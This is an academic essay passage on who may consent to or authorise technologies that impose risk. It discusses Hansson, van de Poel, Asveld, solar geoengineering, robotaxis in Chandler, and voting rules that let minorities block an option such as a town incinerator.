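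It is less clear how the criterion applies to someone the risk kills. The system may have been to her advantage when the company exposed her, but it turned out very badly for her. Contractualists, who hold that a risk is permissible only if everyone concerned could in principle agree to it, face the same problem. Erman and Möller report that many of them judge in advance, weighing each person's chance of harm against the benefits of the activity, while Sune Holm defends judging by the actual effects. Hansson weighs the benefits against the risk, so he seems closer to those who judge in advance. Compensation can't do much for a neighbour who dies, but it would help one who falls ill, and Endörfer thinks it is likely to be very important in finding a compromise between banning highly beneficial activities and simply allowing them.

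### Who judges fairness and advantage

Hansson acknowledges that his criterion needs to be more specific. For example, it doesn't settle who judges whether a system is equitable. If the company's analysts did, experts would again be deciding a moral question for everyone else. Hansson's demand that the public participate in a decision from the start suggests a better answer, since people could then discuss what would be fair before anyone draws up a plan. But they would eventually have to decide, and a majority might think it equitable to put the plants where the minority lives.

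If the system is fair and the woman by the fence gains from it, Hansson's criterion allows the company to expose her to the risk even if she says no. Hansson describes his approach as treating her as "a sovereign individual who has a right to a fair treatment". She can insist on fair terms, but she is less sovereign than a patient, who can refuse even a treatment that would clearly benefit her.

It also matters whose values determine her advantage. If she has no use for most of what industry produces, the system might do her no good by her own standards, and then nobody would be allowed to expose her to its risks. A few people like her could bring back the stalemate. Officials could avoid this by using most people's values, but they would then be overruling her about what is good for her.

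Hansson's criterion differs from hypothetical consent because it depends on how the system affects a person's life, not on whether she would agree to it if she thought clearly. However, one of his objections to hypothetical consent was that people follow different rules when they decide under risk, and that nobody has shown that they would reach a consensus. The same differences affect what is to a person's advantage. One woman might give up a good deal of comfort to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, while her sister in the same house would accept that risk for slightly cheaper heating. If each sister's own attitude to risk counts, the same system could be to one's advantage and not to the other's. Otherwise, somebody must choose a single attitude to apply to both.

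## Who may authorise a technology whose risks are not yet known

To apply Hansson's criterion, somebody has to estimate the risks and benefits of a whole system. The valve company could estimate its plant's risks from the record of similar plants, but this is not possible for what van de Poel calls an experimental technology, one with too little operating experience for anyone to judge its risks and benefits from it yet. He counts Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, as experimental, but not a new bridge of a known design. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have very little experience of disposing of the waste.

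Waiting until the risks are known doesn't solve the problem. David Collingridge explained why in 1980, and van de Poel calls it the control dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what it will do to society, so people who approve it then can't be fully informed. By the time people find out, so much may depend on the technology that it is hard to change or refuse.

If the people affected can't each have a veto, they might have a right to vote on the decision, to take part in discussing it, or only to hear it justified. Proposals for who should authorise new technologies differ mainly in which of these rights they offer.

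### Why patients can decide alone

Asveld would give each person less power over a technology than a patient has over her treatment. She argues for this by comparing the aims of medicine and technology, what people know about their risks, and how closed they are to outsiders. She deliberately leaves aside how many people a technology affects.

People are more willing to accept medicine's methods because patients and doctors share an aim. Asveld gives the example of genetic modification, which the public debated fiercely while paying little attention to the modified micro-organisms used for health. Trust also depends on who is asking. Several people interviewed about biobanks, which store samples for medical research, said they would be less willing to give their DNA to a company.

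The risks of medicine are also easier to describe. Researchers test a drug under controlled conditions, and professionals control who takes it. By the time a patient decides whether to take it, experts have mostly settled how large the risk is, so she only has to judge whether the risk is worth taking. People use most technologies in much less controlled conditions, and engineers' risk estimates rest on assumptions about how people will use a product and what might make it fail. Opponents of the third-generation phone antennas cited many scientific publications that reported harm to health. Public advisory bodies called this evidence flawed, but an outsider could hardly tell the two sets of publications apart.

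Someone who consults a doctor has already accepted the basic ideas of conventional medicine. If she doubted them, she could have gone to an alternative practitioner or stayed at home. A resident who finds an antenna on the roof opposite has made no such choice, so she may reasonably want to discuss questions that a patient has already settled.

Asveld wants a wider debate in which people could question both a project's aims and the estimates of its risks. She describes participatory technology assessments, which many European countries have held, as resembling informed consent in that lay participants learn about a technology and its risks and then form an opinion. But that opinion is only advice, and the participants have no vote in the decision.

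Asveld argues against giving laypeople a binding say because estimating a technological risk is hard to separate from evaluating it, and laypeople have authority only over the evaluation. But if an engineer's estimate already contains moral assumptions, the engineer isn't the sole authority on it either. The argument therefore seems to support deciding together rather than letting experts decide after listening to laypeople. Asveld acknowledges that she takes both practices as they are, and that someone might argue for changing them.

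### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel accepts Hansson's objection to individual vetoes and adds that the information people would need to consent may not exist. In a clinical trial, researchers usually know which effects are possible, even if they are unsure how likely each one is. An experimental technology may cause harms that no one has thought of, so even if a company told people living nearby everything it knew, they still wouldn't know what they were agreeing to.

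*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy. For example, a volunteer might reasonably join a trial with unknown dangers if the researchers admitted their ignorance, an independent board could stop the trial and she could leave at any time. This may well answer van de Poel's point about information, but only where people can refuse for themselves alone, which they can't do with a power station because one person's refusal still decides the matter for everyone.

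Van de Poel looks for other ways to protect what informed consent protects. He starts from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for medicine: non-maleficence (doing no harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He examines how the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American rules for research apply these principles, then derives sixteen conditions for introducing an experimental technology.

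Seven of these aim to limit harm. For example, the people introducing a technology should first learn what they can in other ways, scale up gradually, watch for harm and be ready to stop. They should also avoid making society dependent on the technology, which is a direct response to the control dilemma. Van de Poel requires that it be reasonable to expect some benefits for society, but not that they outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough to make that comparison. Hansson's criterion requires it, so it is hard to apply at this stage.

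Four conditions come from respect for autonomy:

- The people exposed are informed.
- Democratically legitimised bodies approve the experiment.
- The people exposed can influence how others set it up, carry it out, monitor it, evaluate it, adapt it and stop it.
- They can withdraw from it.

Van de Poel calls the approval a form of collective consent. He does not specify which body should give it, so it could be a parliament or a town council. A resident's only part in the decision may then be a vote in the last election, perhaps for the losing side. Van de Poel recognises that a majority could use this power to demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few people, and he relies on the other conditions to prevent that.

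The condition on influence partly answers Hansson's objection that consent comes too late, because it gives people a part in setting up the experiment. The condition also continues to apply after the release, when much of the relevant information about an experimental technology first becomes available. A single act of consent at the start could not take that information into account.

Van de Poel sets three conditions of justice. Vulnerable people should be left out of the experiment, get extra protection or gain particularly from the technology. Potential hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed. Any harm should be reversible or, if that is impossible, the victims should be compensated. These conditions resemble Hansson's demand for an equitable system, but van de Poel applies them to one technology at a time. The risk to the valve plant's neighbours, who gain only from what other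 plants make, could therefore pass Hansson's test and perhaps fail van de Poel's.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet when a technology endangers everyone nearby at once. Someone who lives beside an experimental reactor can withdraw only by moving away or having the reactor shut down, and if she could insist on a shutdown, she would have a veto after all.

In *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Mollen (2025) finds the same difficulty in tests of new technologies outside the laboratory, such as self-driving cars on public roads and predictive policing in nightlife districts. Mollen argues that these tests need ethical guidelines and independent oversight, but that researchers could not uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering what they do. One reason is that it is hard to identify the individuals involved when a test takes place in public,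 which is close to Hansson's first objection. Mollen also considers people who live in homes that double as laboratories, and asks whether the burden of withdrawing amounts to a penalty.

A consent requirement should not be dropped merely because it would force severe changes to a practice. The rules adopted after Nuremberg and Tuskegee also forced some researchers to stop what they had been doing. A defender of consent could say that a company should test its product elsewhere if testing it in a street would enrol everyone who walks by. This is plausible if the street is merely a convenient place for the test, but less so if the product would save many lives and only a street test can show whether it works.

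Van de Poel treats all sixteen conditions as prima facie obligations, much as Hansson treats the right against risk. Van de Poel wants people to use the conditions to argue about a technology, not as a checklist. The neighbour of the reactor could therefore demand to know why she must stay in an experiment she wants to leave. The operator would owe her a good answer, but someone else would decide whether it was good enough.

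### Geoengineering and the whole world's consent

Solar geoengineering is meant to cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. People could not withdraw from its effects by moving elsewhere. Even so, the Oxford Principles, proposed rules for governing geoengineering, say that researchers should notify and consult the people their research affects, and "ideally obtain" their prior informed consent.

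Wong distinguishes three possible meanings of consent here. In the Oxford Principles, consent means explicit consent, in which people actually agree to the proposal. Obtaining it raises all the difficulties Hansson describes, on a global scale.

The second is implied consent, which one infers from how people behave in a similar situation. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a study of moral decisions in traffic, gives the everyday example of people consenting to a certain level of risk by walking, cycling or driving on the roads. Someone might argue that people who accept this much risk from traffic have in effect accepted any technology that is no more dangerous. Wong objects that the comparison requires an objective measure of risk, and geoengineering involves uncertainties that such measures don't capture. The argument also assumes that people apply the same values everywhere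 and don't change them over time. A woman who crosses a busy road to get to work hasn't thereby agreed to an equal chance of losing her harvest, so the experts who made the comparison would in practice be deciding for her.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions. These may be ideal, as in Rawls's thought experiment, or closer to real life, with unequal power and scarce resources. Wong sees a risk that the consent becomes redundant, because if the fairness of the conditions makes the decision legitimate, one could appeal to that fairness directly. People would also have to accept the conditions as fair. Wong doubts they would, since geoengineering affects what a good life and a good society could be, and reasonable people disagree deeply about both.

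Wong doesn't choose between the three. A person's preference depends on their idea of democracy. Someone who thinks a decision is legitimate only if everyone subject to it can take part tends to ask for explicit consent, whereas someone who favours representative government may be satisfied with hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2024) makes the related argument that critics who consider the technology incompatible with democracy wrongly treat deliberative democracy, in which decisions must come out of public discussion, as the only valid kind.

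Wong suggests that one could choose a model of consent to suit the technique and the political beliefs of the people affected. That might work for a local project, but sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere would affect people of every political belief, so no single model would suit them all.

Wong reports that Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research in 2009, but by 2013 had rejected the medical version of it and replaced it with political legitimacy. They now held that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Under this proposal, a farmer would have representatives and rights, but no power to refuse. Wong thinks the proposal still relies on implied or hypothetical consent, or on people having delegated the decision.

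The proposal needs an institution that represents everyone affected, but a national government represents only its own citizens. Governments are already making some of these decisions. The Planetary Security Initiative (2025) reports that Britain has authorised outdoor experiments and that Australia has carried out cloud-brightening experiments over the Great Barrier Reef. Private start-ups sell credits for sending up balloons of sulphur dioxide. National approval may be enough for a small trial with local effects. *The Space to Think is Not a Luxury*, a statement on research into solar geoengineering, takes roughly this view. It holds that legitimacy requires "not universal consent but proportional, credible process", with governance that grows with the stakes. But the stakes are highest for deployment, which would still need approval from an institution that represents everyone affected.

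Lawford-Smith argues that the world could in principle authorise solar geoengineering through large-scale representative sampling. A truly random sample of 1,000 people would estimate the share in favour to within about three percentage points, however large the population. But each person's chance of being asked would be about one in eight million, so almost everyone would depend on strangers to give the answer they would have given themselves.

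Her experimental findings from Australia indicate that people there would not authorise solar geoengineering. She concludes that if this result can be generalised, no single actor could permissibly deploy it. So even without an individual veto, approval isn't guaranteed, because a majority can refuse it.

In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that others may override states' or citizens' refusal of solar geoengineering if those refusing are primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This has some intuitive force, since a man who has set fire to a shared house is in a poor position to object when the other residents turn on the hoses, even if the water will ruin his furniture.

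But the comparison with someone who started a fire is harder to apply when a country refuses, because many citizens of a high-emitting state have emitted little themselves, and some were born after most of the emissions. The argument also doesn't justify overriding a refusal by people who have contributed almost nothing, such as subsistence farmers who fear for their rainfall. If even one such group refused, those who wanted to go ahead would need another justification. Even where someone has lost the authority to refuse, the argument doesn't establish who may approve the technology.

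### Self-driving cars and other AI systems

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving taxis and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that the company "didn't ask us" about taking part in its test. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that the company wronged the residents even if its cars never hurt them, because it dominated them, meaning that it could decide how much danger to put them in without any adequate check on its power.

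The idea comes from republican political theory, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Hansson's criterion alone would miss this kind of dependence. It would allow self-driving taxis in Chandler if they made the streets safer for everyone and residents shared fairly in the gains, even if the company could change the software the next day without answering to anyone. Residents would then still depend on the company's goodwill, though Hansson's separate demand for public participation would give them some protection.

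Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) combine this idea with Hansson's distinction between those who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. The passengers in a robotaxi depend on its developer, but the developer doesn't dominate them, because they chose to ride and can hold it accountable. Other road users made no such choice. They can't keep the cars off their roads except by campaigning for a ban, and they have no control beyond the traffic laws over how the developer runs the cars. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the developer dominates these road users.

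The remedy Douglas and colleagues describe is much weaker than a veto. Power over others is not arbitrary, on their account, if it is limited by effective rules known to both sides, or if the people exposed have asked someone to decide for them and can hold that person to account. They also count the developer's own ethical responsibilities among the limits. These responsibilities will do little to protect a pedestrian unless somebody can enforce them, because otherwise she relies on the developer's conscience. A regulator that neither profits from the cars nor bears their risks could enforce them, but the pedestrian would then depend on the regulator.

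The application to robotaxis is theirs, not Hansson's. His own work includes *Self-Driving Vehicles* (Hansson and Lundgren 2021), an overview of the ethics of self-driving vehicles that covers social conflict over the cars and the public's low tolerance for accidents the cars cause. In *Digital Technology in Healthcare*, Hansson and Fröding (2024) urge politicians and hospital directors to make sure that AI doesn't deprive patients of human contact or make healthcare less just.

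Others have proposed ways for groups to authorise AI systems. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) suggests that representative assemblies could consent to data collection on behalf of users, who could still opt out. This makes the proposal more like medical consent, because an unhappy user can leave without affecting the others. But AI in public places also affects people who never use it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) gives the example of maps, scores and forecasts that influence how a city treats a neighbourhood, and calls for collective governance alongside protections for individuals.

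*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that stakeholders authorise each use of an AI system separately. They could vote yes or no before development begins, or set minimum requirements, such as a limit on bias in a program that sorts job applications. Setting requirements suits an experimental technology because people can do it before anyone knows how the system will perform, but it protects them only against dangers that someone has thought to test for.

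Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, work out mathematically how a group could consent without giving every member a veto. Each voter compares the options and says which she finds acceptable. The group may accept any number of options, including none. One of their rules gives minorities a power to block that depends on their size. Among n voters, a group S of |S| members can block an option if no member finds it acceptable and the options that every member prefers to it make up a share greater than 1 − |S|/n of all the options.

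Suppose 1,000 residents are considering ten ways of dealing with the town's rubbish, one of which is an incinerator. If 101 residents rank the incinerator last, they can block it, because they all prefer 90 per cent of the options to it and the rule requires more than 89.9 per cent for a group of that size. A group of 100 would be one person too small. No single resident has a veto, so the rule avoids Hansson's stalemate. But ten neighbours whose lives were in danger could not block the incinerator on their own, since the rule depends on the number of objectors, not on how much each has at stake. Dong and colleagues also develop a version in which a minority's power depends on how many voters approve of the option it is challenging.

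The minority's power also depends on how many options there are. If the only choices were to build the incinerator or to do nothing, its opponents could prefer at most half the options to it, so they would need 501 people to block it. A company that offered only one finished plan would therefore remove the minority's protection before anyone voted. It could do much the same with a longer list by including enough proposals that the neighbours would like even less.
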